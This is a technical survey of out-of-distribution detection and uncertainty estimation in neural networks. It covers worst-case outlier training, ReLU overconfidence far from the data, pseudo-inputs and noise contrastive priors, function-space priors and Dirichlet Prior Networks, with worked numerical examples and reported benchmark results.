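To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues train against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training outliers. The term λLW then becomes λL · max(W − ρ, 0). In the example, ρ = 2 reduces it from 0.6 to 0.2, and ρ = 3 removes it. The gap closes completely only if the test outliers lie within ρ of the training outliers.

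A larger ρ raises the minimum in the bound, because the network has to be uncertain about more kinds of input. If ρ is large enough, the worst-case set includes the ID distribution itself, and the network would have to be both confident and uncertain about the same images. This is a particular problem for near-OOD inputs, because a ρ large enough to reach test outliers close to the ID data will nearly reach the ID data as well.

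In practice, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL) changes the features of each training outlier in ten steps rather than searching over distributions directly. Each step is meant to increase the loss, with a penalty for moving the features too far. The distances are therefore between features, which also change as the network trains, so the theorem doesn't translate into a guarantee about images.

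Still, DAL improved detection in the group's experiments, which used 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers. With ID images counted as positives, the mean FPR95 over five far-OOD test sets fell from 4.7% to 2.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% for CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as test outliers, the FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, but the AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%.

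### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, can be highly confident even on inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it is linear on either side of zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

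As an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, it follows a straight path that can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the path eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit has the form t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants for class k. The logit with the largest v_k · x exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with t, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction unless two classes have exactly the same v_k in that region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

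The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers networks trained on outliers. For example, a one-dimensional classifier with two classes might have ID data near zero and training outliers only within [−6, 6]. Suppose training holds its confidence at 0.5 at x = 6, and beyond that point, where there are no training data, the difference between the two logits grows as 0.5(x − 6). The difference is then 2 at x = 10, which gives a confidence of 0.88, and 10 at x = 26, which gives 0.99995.

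Adding an outlier at x = 26 could lower the confidence there, but confidence could rise again further out, because any finite set has an outermost point. The loss would permit a slope of exactly zero beyond that point, but nothing enforces it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) shows this pattern for Outlier Exposure on a synthetic two-class dataset, where confidence first falls with distance from the data, then rises again.

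Hein and colleagues tested the effect in image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They compared ordinary training with a method that lowers confidence on smoothed noise and on the highest-confidence images they could find near it. Scaling usually pushes pixel values outside the valid range, so they also clipped the values back into that range and measured how often confidence exceeded 95%.

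| ID data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Noise training usually moved the problem further away but never removed it. The last two columns matter more for real images, because the theorem doesn't directly apply within the limited range of pixel values. In those columns, the training helped a great deal except on house numbers, where half of the clipped images still received high confidence.

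Low confidence on a sample of noise doesn't guarantee low confidence near it. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise images, and its average confidence on new noise was 10%, the same as a uniform prediction over the ten classes. But when they searched around each noise image for the one with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 98.5%. Including this search in training kept it to 11.2%. Neither version helped the classifier detect CIFAR-100 images, for which the AUROC was 85.6% with ordinary training and about 85% with either kind of noise training.

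### Remedies with a provable limit

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) combines the classifier with two explicit density models, one for ID data and one for outliers. The combined model's prediction has the same form as that of the optimal Outlier Exposure classifier, a blend of the class probabilities and the uniform distribution. Here, however, the densities p(x|i) and p(x|o) are mixtures of Gaussians, whose behaviour far from the data is known. The outlier Gaussians are all wider than the ID Gaussians, so far from the data the outlier density dominates and the prediction approaches 1/K for every class, whatever the network's logits are.

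In one dimension, let the ID and outlier densities be centred at zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and let there be two classes and λ = 1. At x = 6, the outlier density is about 365,000 times the ID density, so the confidence can't exceed 0.500002. At x = 1, the ID density is larger, and the confidence can be as high as 0.79, whether the input is ID or OOD.

The same densities give an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around a chosen point. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and computed the largest ball around each in which their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was provably at most 11%. They then searched these balls for images that other methods would classify with high confidence. In every ball, they found an image for which an Outlier Exposure classifier's confidence was higher than its median confidence on CIFAR-10 images.

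But the certified balls contain noise and none of the training or test images. The method's ability to detect real photographs still depends on its training outliers, which came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, slightly below the 95.3% for Outlier Exposure. With the datasets reversed, its AUROC was 80.2% and Outlier Exposure's was 81.6%.

Rashid and colleagues change the output layer instead. The logits of the known classes are linear in the network's features, as usual, but the logit of an added "none" class depends on the squares of the features, with positive weights. If the features keep growing with distance, the "none" class eventually has the largest logit. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens for ReLU networks in almost every direction they consider.

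Suppose the one-dimensional classifier from earlier has a single feature, equal to x − 6 beyond x = 6. The leading known class has a logit of half the feature, and the none class has a logit of 0.1 times the feature squared. At x = 26, the logits are 10 and 40, so the none class has almost all the probability. At x = 8, they are 1 and 0.4, so the known class still wins. The two logits are equal at x = 11. The theorem guarantees only that such a crossing exists, not how far away it is. For near-OOD inputs, Rashid and colleagues rely on training the none class with outliers, as in other explicit methods.

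They also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, already keeps the logits bounded and so prevents confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. But bounded logits can still produce a confidence of 99%, so this doesn't ensure that the network is uncertain there.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) calculates a lower bound on the AUROC for near-OOD images when an adversary may slightly alter every test outlier. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, its main method has an ordinary AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 96.1% for Outlier Exposure. Its guaranteed AUROC is 42.2%, which is higher than Outlier Exposure's zero but still below chance. The method's discriminator, used alone, has a guaranteed AUROC of 61.6% but an ordinary AUROC of only 67.7%. These bounds cover only small changes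 to the images in the test set, so they provide no guarantee for a new kind of outlier.

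## What do pseudo-observations do to epistemic uncertainty?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior belief is often equivalent to a few invented data points. This suggests making a network uncertain away from its training data by inventing points there, called pseudo-observations, and training on them. But a model becomes more certain when it receives data, whether real or invented. Several methods avoid this problem by setting a target for the network's prediction at the invented inputs, but the resulting uncertainty is not always epistemic.

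Most of this work concerns regression, where the network predicts a number, usually as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance.

### A prior as invented data

Suppose the weights of cats vary around an unknown average with a variance of 1, and our prior for the average is a normal distribution with mean 4 kg and variance 0.25. If we had no prior and weighed four cats, the variance of our estimate would also be 1/4 = 0.25. The prior is therefore equivalent to four invented cats that average 4 kg. If we then weigh four real cats that average 5 kg, our new estimate is 4.5 kg, with a variance of 1/8.

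Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) start from this equivalence in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*. They point out that a prior on a network's output would require invented data at infinitely many inputs. In practice, researchers have to choose a finite set of invented inputs, or pseudo-inputs.

### Why invented evidence lowers uncertainty

Let f(x) be the value that the network should predict at input x, and suppose our belief about it has variance v. We add a pseudo-observation at x with noise variance t. For normal distributions, the inverses of the variances add up, so the new variance is

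1 / (1/v + 1/t) = vt/(v + t)

With v = 1, the variance after one pseudo-observation is 0.5 for t = 1 and 0.9 for t = 9. It is below v for any finite t, whatever the invented value is. One very noisy pseudo-observation does little harm, but the effect accumulates. After 81 pseudo-observations with t = 9, the variance is 0.1.

The uncertainty also falls at nearby inputs. If f(x) and f(x′) both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a pseudo-observation at x with t = 1 reduces the variance at x′ to 0.68.

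The invented cats also reduced uncertainty. They produced a prior with some uncertainty in it, but that prior replaced complete ignorance, which has infinite variance. A Bayesian network already has a prior through its weights, so adding invented data can only narrow that prior.

The total predictive variance can still rise. If the network learns from the invented labels that the noise at x has variance 9, it will predict a total variance of about 9.9, of which 0.9 is epistemic. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that the method had worked.

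The alternative is to specify how uncertain the network should be. Suppose the network's belief about f(x) at a pseudo-input has mean m and standard deviation s, and the target is a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is then

ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2

This is 0.81 for s = 0.5, zero for s = 1 and 0.32 for s = 2, so training on it pushes s towards 1 from either side. If we treated the pseudo-observation as evidence, the loss would instead contain s²/(2t), which always decreases as s decreases.

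### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, use this kind of target. Their network has fixed weights except in the layer that outputs the mean, where the weights have a learned normal distribution. The variance of the predicted mean is the epistemic uncertainty, and a separate output gives the noise. Training works as follows:

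1. Take a batch of real examples and add random noise to each input.
2. For each noisy input, set a wide normal distribution as the target for the predicted mean. Its centre is the label of the original example.
3. Minimise the usual loss on the real examples plus the KL divergence between the target and the network's distribution for its mean at the noisy input.

Centring the target on the original label keeps the network's predictions reasonable near the data while making them less certain. The target applies only to the epistemic part of the prediction, so the network can't meet it by increasing its noise estimate.

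An ordinary Bayesian network has a similar loss, but its KL term compares distributions over weights. Hafner and colleagues derive their loss by converting that term into one that compares distributions over outputs. This conversion is approximate because many weight settings give the same outputs.

They tested the method mainly through active learning, in which the model chooses which examples to label next. It picks an example with a probability proportional to

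(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)²

An input with an epistemic variance of 3 gets a weight of 16 if its noise variance is 1, but only 4 if its noise variance is 3. Treating noise as epistemic uncertainty therefore wastes labels on noisy inputs.

On a one-dimensional task, the models could get labels only in two bands of the input and had to predict everywhere else. Bayes by Backprop, a standard method for training Bayesian networks, overfitted the first few labels and was overconfident outside the bands. Adding the noise contrastive prior prevented this and lowered the test error.

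The second task was to predict flight delays from eight variables. The models started with 10 labels and added 10 more at a time from a pool of 700,000, and the test flights came from a later period. Bayes by Backprop fitted its training labels about equally well with or without the new prior. On the test flights, the version with the new prior had a lower error and gave the true delays a higher probability. The result did not depend much on the amount of noise added to the inputs.

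The advantage disappeared when the models trained on all 700,000 flights. The root-mean-square error was 24.59 minutes for Bayes by Backprop and 24.71 with the new prior, and the average log-probability of the true delays was the same. One would expect this if the method mainly adds epistemic uncertainty, because very little of that uncertainty should remain after training on so many similar flights.

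### Pseudo-inputs in low-density regions

Adding noise to a training example often produces another valid input. To avoid this, Segonne and colleagues estimate the density of the training inputs with a mixture of Gaussians. They draw pseudo-inputs from the data, then move each one in the direction that lowers the density fastest, usually for five steps. A point at the edge of a cluster moves outwards, and one beside a gap moves into it.

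Their network predicts a mean and, separately, a Gamma distribution for the precision (the inverse of the variance), with parameters α(x) and β(x). The resulting predictive variance is β/(α − 1). At real inputs, the training loss combines the fit to the labels with a penalty for departing from a Gamma prior. At pseudo-inputs, the loss includes only the penalty, so these inputs need no invented labels and add no evidence. They train the mean first and hold it fixed while training the variance, so the pseudo-inputs can't make the mean less accurate.

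In the experiments, pseudo-inputs close to the data worked better than distant ones. The table shows how far the network's precision distribution was from the prior outside the data (lower is better). The distant pseudo-inputs came from adding noise with a standard deviation of 15 to standardised inputs.

| Pseudo-inputs | Power plant data (4 inputs) | White wine data (11 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
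| Near the data | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far from the data | 0.023 | 0.941 |

The test measures whether the network reaches its target, but the target itself could be wrong. Segonne and colleagues checked the predictions themselves on twelve regression datasets and on "gap" versions of them, which held out the middle third of the examples along each input variable. On the gap versions, adding pseudo-inputs raised the average log-likelihood of the true labels on seven datasets and lowered it on four. On the original versions, it rose on only three and fell on eight. Pseudo-inputs therefore seem to make predictions slightly worse on familiar inputs and slightly better on unfamiliar ones, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

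The comparison with other methods is hard to use. Bayes by Backprop had the best log-likelihood on 11 of the 24 datasets, but its reported error on red wine quality was 0.01, while the other methods outside this family had errors of about 0.8. Such a large difference suggests a mistake in the experiment. The error of 0.10 for noise contrastive priors on the same dataset also looks suspicious, which weakens the claim by Segonne and colleagues that these priors significantly harm the mean prediction.

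The method was also applied to variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct the image from it. The pseudo-inputs were codes that lie away from those of the training images. The baseline was an ordinary Gaussian autoencoder.

| Data | Log-likelihood, baseline | Log-likelihood, new method | Sample error, baseline | Sample error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
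| Clothing | 2,216 | 2,350 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| House numbers | 4,305 | 4,133 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,931 | 2,669 | 0.154 | 0.129 |

Samples from the new model were closer to the original images on all three datasets, but its log-likelihood was worse on both colour datasets. Segonne and colleagues blame this on using one prior for every pixel and colour channel. The new model also uses a different output distribution from the baseline, so the pseudo-inputs may not have caused all the changes.

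They report better results than the previous best method on an OOD detection task, distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits. But for this task they changed the prior so that its variance grew with distance from the nearest cluster of training codes, which means the network learned a distance rule that they had put into the target.

### Prior augmented data

*Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data* (Willette, Lee and Hwang, 2021) trains a second network to generate the pseudo-inputs. For each real input, this generator averages the encodings of several neighbours and turns the result into a new input. Its loss favours pseudo-inputs that get confident predictions from the main network, differ from one another and stay close to real data. Removing the confidence term made little difference in most of the paper's tests, so searching for overconfident predictions may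 not be necessary.

The main network then trains to give predictions closer to a prior at each pseudo-input. The weight of this penalty is

1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where d is the distance to the nearest real input and ℓ sets the scale. With ℓ = 1, the weight is 0.005 at d = 0.1, 0.39 at d = 1 and 0.99 at d = 3, so a pseudo-input that lands almost on top of a real example has hardly any effect.

In regression, the penalty pushes the predicted standard deviation towards 1 but does not act on the predicted mean. Willette and colleagues describe this as raising epistemic uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, however, each member would learn to predict a standard deviation of 1 at the pseudo-inputs, and nothing in the loss would push the members' means apart. The usual decomposition treats the average of the members' variances as aleatoric uncertainty, so the penalty raises the aleatoric part.

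The predictions often improve anyway. Willette and colleagues clustered eight datasets and held out whole clusters for testing. Adding their method to four models, including deep ensembles, improved the log-likelihood in 21 of the 32 comparisons and calibration in 22. It helped most when the original model was badly wrong. The negative log-likelihood of a deep ensemble fell from 6.83 to 3.61 on housing data, but rose from 2.39 to 3.78 on yacht data, where the ensemble had done well. Wider predictive distributions reduce the penalty for large errors but increase it for small ones.

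For classifiers, the method adds an output that controls the softmax temperature, and pseudo-inputs raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which test covariate shift rather than unfamiliar classes, the method reduced the expected calibration error from 26% to 14% for deep ensembles and from 38% to 5% for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. It increased the error from 10% to 17% for SWAG, which samples weights from around the end of training.

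### Invented labels in a model of flames

Pash, Hassanaly and Yellapantula (2024) treat pseudo-observations as ordinary training data in their study of turbulent flames, *a priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models*. Simulations of flames often compute only the larger movements of the gas and use a "closure model" to estimate the effect of the smaller ones. They train a Bayesian neural network with ten input variables as the closure model.

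They generate random points in a box whose sides are 40% longer than the range of the training data. A normalizing flow, a type of neural network, then estimates the density at each point. They discard any point with a density above the lowest density of any real example. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the accept and reject steps, but the text is correct.) Each remaining point gets a random label from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the real labels.

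The network trains on these labels as if they were measurements, so they reduce its epistemic variance according to the formula vt/(v + t). With v = 1, a hundred independent labels with variance 1 at the same input reduce the epistemic variance of the mean to about 0.01. The network's noise output learns the spread of the invented labels. Pash and colleagues measure success by how closely the aleatoric variance matches that spread, and the match improved as they added more synthetic points. Their network can learn to report a recognisably high variance outside the data, but this variance is aleatoric rather than epistemic.

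The invented labels can also be real evidence. Pash and colleagues suggest taking them from a physics-based model and adding noise to reflect the model's errors. If the model is reasonably accurate outside the training data, its predictions carry information that justifies lower epistemic uncertainty.

In a one-dimensional example, a network trained first on synthetic data and then on real data forgot what it had learned from the synthetic data. Training on both at once worked better. In the flame model, however, adding synthetic points shifted the predictions on real data, and the shift grew faster once there were about as many synthetic points as real ones.

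### Is a trained variance epistemic?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data arrive. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tests this by varying the number of training points. The average uncertainty on OOD inputs began high and fell with more data for a Gaussian process, but was low or zero throughout for ReLU networks. These networks were trained without pseudo-inputs, but we can infer from the losses how networks trained with them should behave.

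Consider a noise contrastive prior in a region with many real labels. Let the noise variance be 1 and let the target have variance 1 and the same centre as the prediction. Most of the noisy inputs also fall in this region. The part of the loss that depends on the epistemic variance s² is

s²/2 + ln s + 1/(2s²)

which is smallest at s² = 0.62. The number of labels does not appear, because the loss of Hafner and colleagues averages over the real examples and gives the KL term a fixed weight. With n labels, Bayes' rule would give 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 for n = 99. One could fix this by reducing the weight of the KL term as data accumulate. Even without that change, the uncertainty can still rank inputs usefully. With a noise variance of 0.01, the optimum is about 0.10 near the data, compared with 1 where only the target applies.

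The method of Segonne and colleagues has a similar property. They split the predictive variance into an aleatoric term, β/α, and an epistemic factor, α/(α − 1). In the main regression experiments, the prior has α = 1.5, which makes the factor 3. The model gives each example its own precision, so one label adds 1/2 to α, and the best α at any real input is 2, however many other labels are nearby. The epistemic factor should therefore be about 2 wherever there are data and 3 elsewhere. This agrees with their one-dimensional example, in which the epistemic part is constant within the data and higher outside.

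So in both methods the variance is largely a learned signal of whether an input is near the training data. The user's choice of prior sets its level outside the data. For these experiments, Segonne and colleagues set the prior variance equal to the model's average squared error on the data. The best total variance outside the data is then the same as in a region of the data with average noise, and only the split between its two parts differs.

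A learned OOD signal can still be useful for active learning. Hafner and colleagues also tested a network with no distribution over its weights. They trained it to classify noisy inputs as OOD, then used its OOD probability in place of epistemic variance to choose which flights to label. Its test error was lower than an ordinary network's. Good active learning results therefore don't prove that a model represents uncertainty about its own parameters.

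### Priors over functions

The targets so far apply to one pseudo-input at a time, so they don't constrain how predictions at different inputs relate to each other. Suppose a model treats f as a constant whose unknown value has variance 1. This model meets a target of variance 1 at every pseudo-input, but a single precise label at any input would remove its uncertainty everywhere.

A prior over functions specifies these relations too. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats training a Bayesian network as inferring a distribution over functions, so one can state prior beliefs about the network's outputs rather than its weights. The paper reports state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates on a range of tasks and good results in medical diagnosis.

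To compute a loss of this kind, one can compare the network with the prior at a finite set of inputs, called context points. The loss is

−Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] + KL[q(f(C)) ‖ p(f(C))]

where C is the set of context points, q is the network's distribution over functions and p is the prior. The KL term compares the joint distribution of all the values f(C), including their correlations.

Context points don't count as evidence in this loss. With no relevant labels, the best q is the prior. Suppose C contains a single input with n real labels, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. The terms that depend on s, the standard deviation of q, are then ns²/2 + s²/2 − ln s. They are smallest at s² = 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance under Bayes' rule. The loss here sums the likelihood over the labels but includes the KL term only once, so the data outweigh the prior as n grows.

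This result assumes that q can take any shape at the context points. A real network may not be able to match the prior there, and the loss does not directly constrain q at inputs outside C. Choosing context points therefore raises much the same problem as choosing training outliers.

Another approach is to build the desired prior into the network before training. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust the activation functions, such as ReLU, until random networks behave like samples from a chosen prior over functions. They found that even one wide hidden layer can match the desired priors well. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) proposes a prior over data instead of weights, arguing that priors over weights cannot distinguish regions with plenty of training data from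 the empty regions between them.

### Gaps between training clusters

A network can be uncertain beyond the edges of its data but overconfident in the gap between two clusters. A straight line shows why. If f is linear and we know its values at −1 and 1, we also know its value at 0, so no uncertainty remains in the gap.

A Gaussian process avoids this if its length scale, the distance over which function values stay correlated, is short enough. With the common squared-exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1 and exact observations at −1 and 1, the posterior variance at 0 is 0.96 for a length scale of 0.5, but only 0.03 for a length scale of 2. The uncertainty in the gap depends almost entirely on the assumed length scale, because there are no data there to correct it.

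*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds the same problem in neural networks. An ensemble and another network whose prior came from random ReLU networks both became confident between clusters, where their predictions were inaccurate. The random ReLU functions were nearly straight lines over the relevant range. A prior with an adjustable length scale preserved uncertainty between clusters but did not consistently improve the correlation between uncertainty and error.

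Pseudo-inputs can raise uncertainty in a gap in the training data if they reach it. Hafner and colleagues assume that high uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread to the rest of the space, and this worked for the two bands in their one-dimensional task. The assumption may be less reliable for wide gaps. If two clusters are separated by 10 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, almost no noisy input reaches the middle. The generator of Willette and colleagues targets gaps more directly, and in their one-dimensional example it raised uncertainty in a gap where the original models were confident.

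### High dimensions and overlap with valid data

Covering the space with pseudo-inputs quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. Making the sides of a box 40% longer multiplies its volume by 29 with the ten variables of the flame model, and by about 10⁴⁴⁹ with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image. Nearly every random point in the larger CIFAR box would look like static.

Adding independent noise to each pixel has the same weakness as the noise outliers used for classifiers, which mostly failed to help with unfamiliar photographs. Hafner et al. left images to future work and suggested correlated noise. For images, Segonne et al. and Willette et al. placed pseudo-inputs among the network's internal codes or features, which have far fewer dimensions than the images. Like the virtual outliers used for classifiers, these pseudo-inputs can only help if the network gives unfamiliar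 images features unlike those of the training images.

The main high-dimensional test without such compression uses a dataset of 12,000 New York property sales with 667 features. Willette and colleagues trained on sales from 2008 and 2009 and tested on later years up to 2019. Their method improved both log-likelihood and calibration. But prices can drift over a decade even for the same kinds of property, and if they did, any method that widens its predictive distributions would help, whether or not it detects unfamiliar properties.

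Pseudo-inputs that land on valid data cause the opposite problem, since the network then learns to be uncertain where it has good evidence. Segonne and colleagues first tried adding Gaussian noise to their training inputs and concluded that this made the model too uncertain. Their density-based method had a higher evidence lower bound, which measures fit to the labels and closeness to the prior, on 8 of 12 datasets. On data about carbon nanotubes, it scored 1.19 and the noise-based method −0.47. The gradient steps probably don't explain most of this advantage, because without them the density-based method scored 1.23 on the same data and did about as well as with them on most of the other datasets.

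Strict filtering also has a drawback. Pash and colleagues keep only pseudo-inputs that are less likely than the least likely of nearly 8 million training examples. This prevents most overlap with valid data, but if the training set has a few extreme examples, it leaves no pseudo-inputs in the thinly populated regions where near-OOD inputs tend to fall.

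## Do Dirichlet networks need training outliers?

A Dirichlet network predicts a distribution over class probabilities, so a single network can in principle distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Training only on labeled in-distribution data doesn't reliably produce this ability. Adding outliers to the training data can, but the network then measures how much an input resembles the in-distribution data, which isn't the same as epistemic uncertainty.

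### Class probabilities as pseudo-counts

An ordinary classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives one set of probabilities for each photograph. A Dirichlet network instead gives a positive number αₖ for each class k. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀, the precision, is the sum of the parameters. The higher the precision, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average.

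The parameters behave like counts. Suppose (1, 1, 1) describes our belief before we see any labels, and we then see five cats and two dogs. Bayes' rule updates the parameters to (6, 3, 1), as Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain in *Prior and Posterior Networks*. A network that outputs (6, 3, 1) for a photograph therefore represents the same belief we would hold after seeing seven relevant labels. These are only pseudo-counts, because the network computes them from the photograph without counting anything.

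The Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third, so both have a total entropy of 1.099 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is 0.265 nats for (1, 1, 1) but only 0.003 for (100, 100, 100). The low-precision output, (1, 1, 1), means "unknown", while the high-precision output, (100, 100, 100), means "known to be ambiguous".

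An ordinary classifier's outputs can also be read as Dirichlet pseudo-counts, with αₖ = exp(logitₖ). The average probabilities are then the usual softmax outputs, and the energy used in energy-based fine-tuning is −ln α₀, where the precision α₀ is the sum of the pseudo-counts. Logits of 2 and 0 give pseudo-counts of 7.4 and 1, while logits of 12 and 10 give about 163,000 and 22,000 with the same average probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that cross-entropy training depends only on this average and leaves the precision undetermined, so another part of the loss has to set it.

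### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales set the precision explicitly. Their Prior Network has a sharp target on ID data and a flat one on training outliers. In a slightly simplified form, the target for a photograph of a cat is (β + 1, 1, 1), with β around 100, and the target for an outlier is (1, 1, 1). The loss is

E_ID[KL(target ‖ prediction)] + γ · E_out[KL(flat ‖ prediction)]

where γ is the weight of the outlier term. They call the resulting mutual information "distributional uncertainty" and keep it separate from uncertainty about the network's weights.

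Some other targets for outliers would represent more epistemic uncertainty than the flat one. At (1, 1, 1), mutual information accounts for only a quarter of the 1.099 nats of entropy, and the usual decomposition counts the rest as aleatoric. At (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the mutual information is 0.844 nats. Ulmer and colleagues describe a later variant that pushes the density for outliers towards the edges of the space of probabilities, to make outliers easier to distinguish from in-distribution inputs that the network is unsure about.

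Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as the training outliers for CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC on three other datasets. Differential entropy measures how spread out the predicted Dirichlet is, and is highest when the Dirichlet is flat.

| Test outliers for CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, largest probability | Prior Network, largest probability | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
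| House numbers | 90.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Scenes | 89.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.5% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

The Prior Network's classification error was 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network. The Prior Network's detection results were much better, but the ordinary network was not trained on outliers. The largest probability alone, without the precision, would have given nearly all of the improvement, so this experiment is stronger evidence for training on outliers than for using a Dirichlet.

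Malinin and Gales suggest that the precision added little because CIFAR-10's classes are distinct and few of its images are ambiguous. To test this, they added strong noise to handwritten digits during training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as test outliers. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% without noise to 58.4% with it, because the network was now also uncertain about the digits. The Prior Network's differential entropy still reached 99.8%. This is good evidence that a Dirichlet can separate uncertainty about ambiguous inputs from uncertainty about unfamiliar ones, which a single set of probabilities mixes together.

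But the Prior Network's mutual information, which should have served the same purpose, had an AUROC of 22.3% on the noisy digits, meaning it was usually higher for digits than for the unfamiliar characters.

### Why the forward KL fails on ambiguous inputs

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) trace a problem of this kind to the loss. Suppose half the training photographs resembling some input show cats and half show dogs. With β = 100, half the targets are (101, 1) and half are (1, 101). On average, the network has to fit a mixture with one peak at "certainly a cat" and another at "certainly a dog".

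The forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ prediction), heavily penalises a prediction that has low density where the target's is high. The best single Dirichlet must therefore cover both peaks, and its parameters are about (0.21, 0.21). Its mutual information is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.19 for the flat (1, 1) that the network learns for outliers, so an ambiguous ID photograph gets more "distributional" uncertainty than an aeroplane. Differential entropy avoids this error because it is lower for (0.21, 0.21), at about −1.9, than for the flat distribution, at zero. This would explain why mutual information failed on the noisy digits and differential entropy succeeded.

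Swapping the two distributions and minimising KL(prediction ‖ target) fixes this. Averaging this reverse divergence over several Dirichlet targets is equivalent, up to a constant, to using a single Dirichlet target with their average parameters. In the example, the average of (101, 1) and (1, 101) is (51, 51), which has a mutual information of only 0.005 nats. On synthetic data with three overlapping classes, the forward loss produced higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data, while the reverse loss kept it low inside the data and high outside.

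The same averaging shows what a Prior Network learns when ID data and outliers overlap. With the reverse loss, the best parameters are

αₖ = 1 + β · p(i|x) · p(k|x,i)

where p(i|x) is again the probability that the input came from the ID data rather than the training outliers, with γ in the role of λ. With K classes, the precision is K + β · p(i|x). A Prior Network therefore estimates the same quantity as a none class or an energy loss, and depends just as much on the choice of outliers. With β = 100, a cat-dog Prior Network would give the wolf from the earlier example a precision of 22 if the outliers came from a web collection (p(i|x) = 0.2) and 101 if they were pictures of furniture (0.99).

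### Results with the reverse loss

The forward loss had also harmed classification. Networks trained with it had an error of 14.7% on CIFAR-10 without the extra cross-entropy term that the original CIFAR-10 network used. The reverse loss reduced this to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for ordinary networks and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. It also worked on CIFAR-100, with an error of 28.1%, compared with 30.4% for ordinary networks.

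The AUROC figures below use mutual information as the OOD score. The training outliers were CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR-100 networks.

| ID data and test outliers | Ensemble of five | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, scenes | 93.2% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 90.3% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
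| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 78.9% | not given | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100, scenes | 85.6% | not given | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 76.5% | not given | 57.8% |

The last row shows the same near-OOD failure as other explicit methods. An ensemble trained without outliers distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images far better than the Prior Network did. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's limited accuracy and an unsuitable set of outliers. A high p(i|x) for CIFAR-10 images may be the cause, as with the none class.

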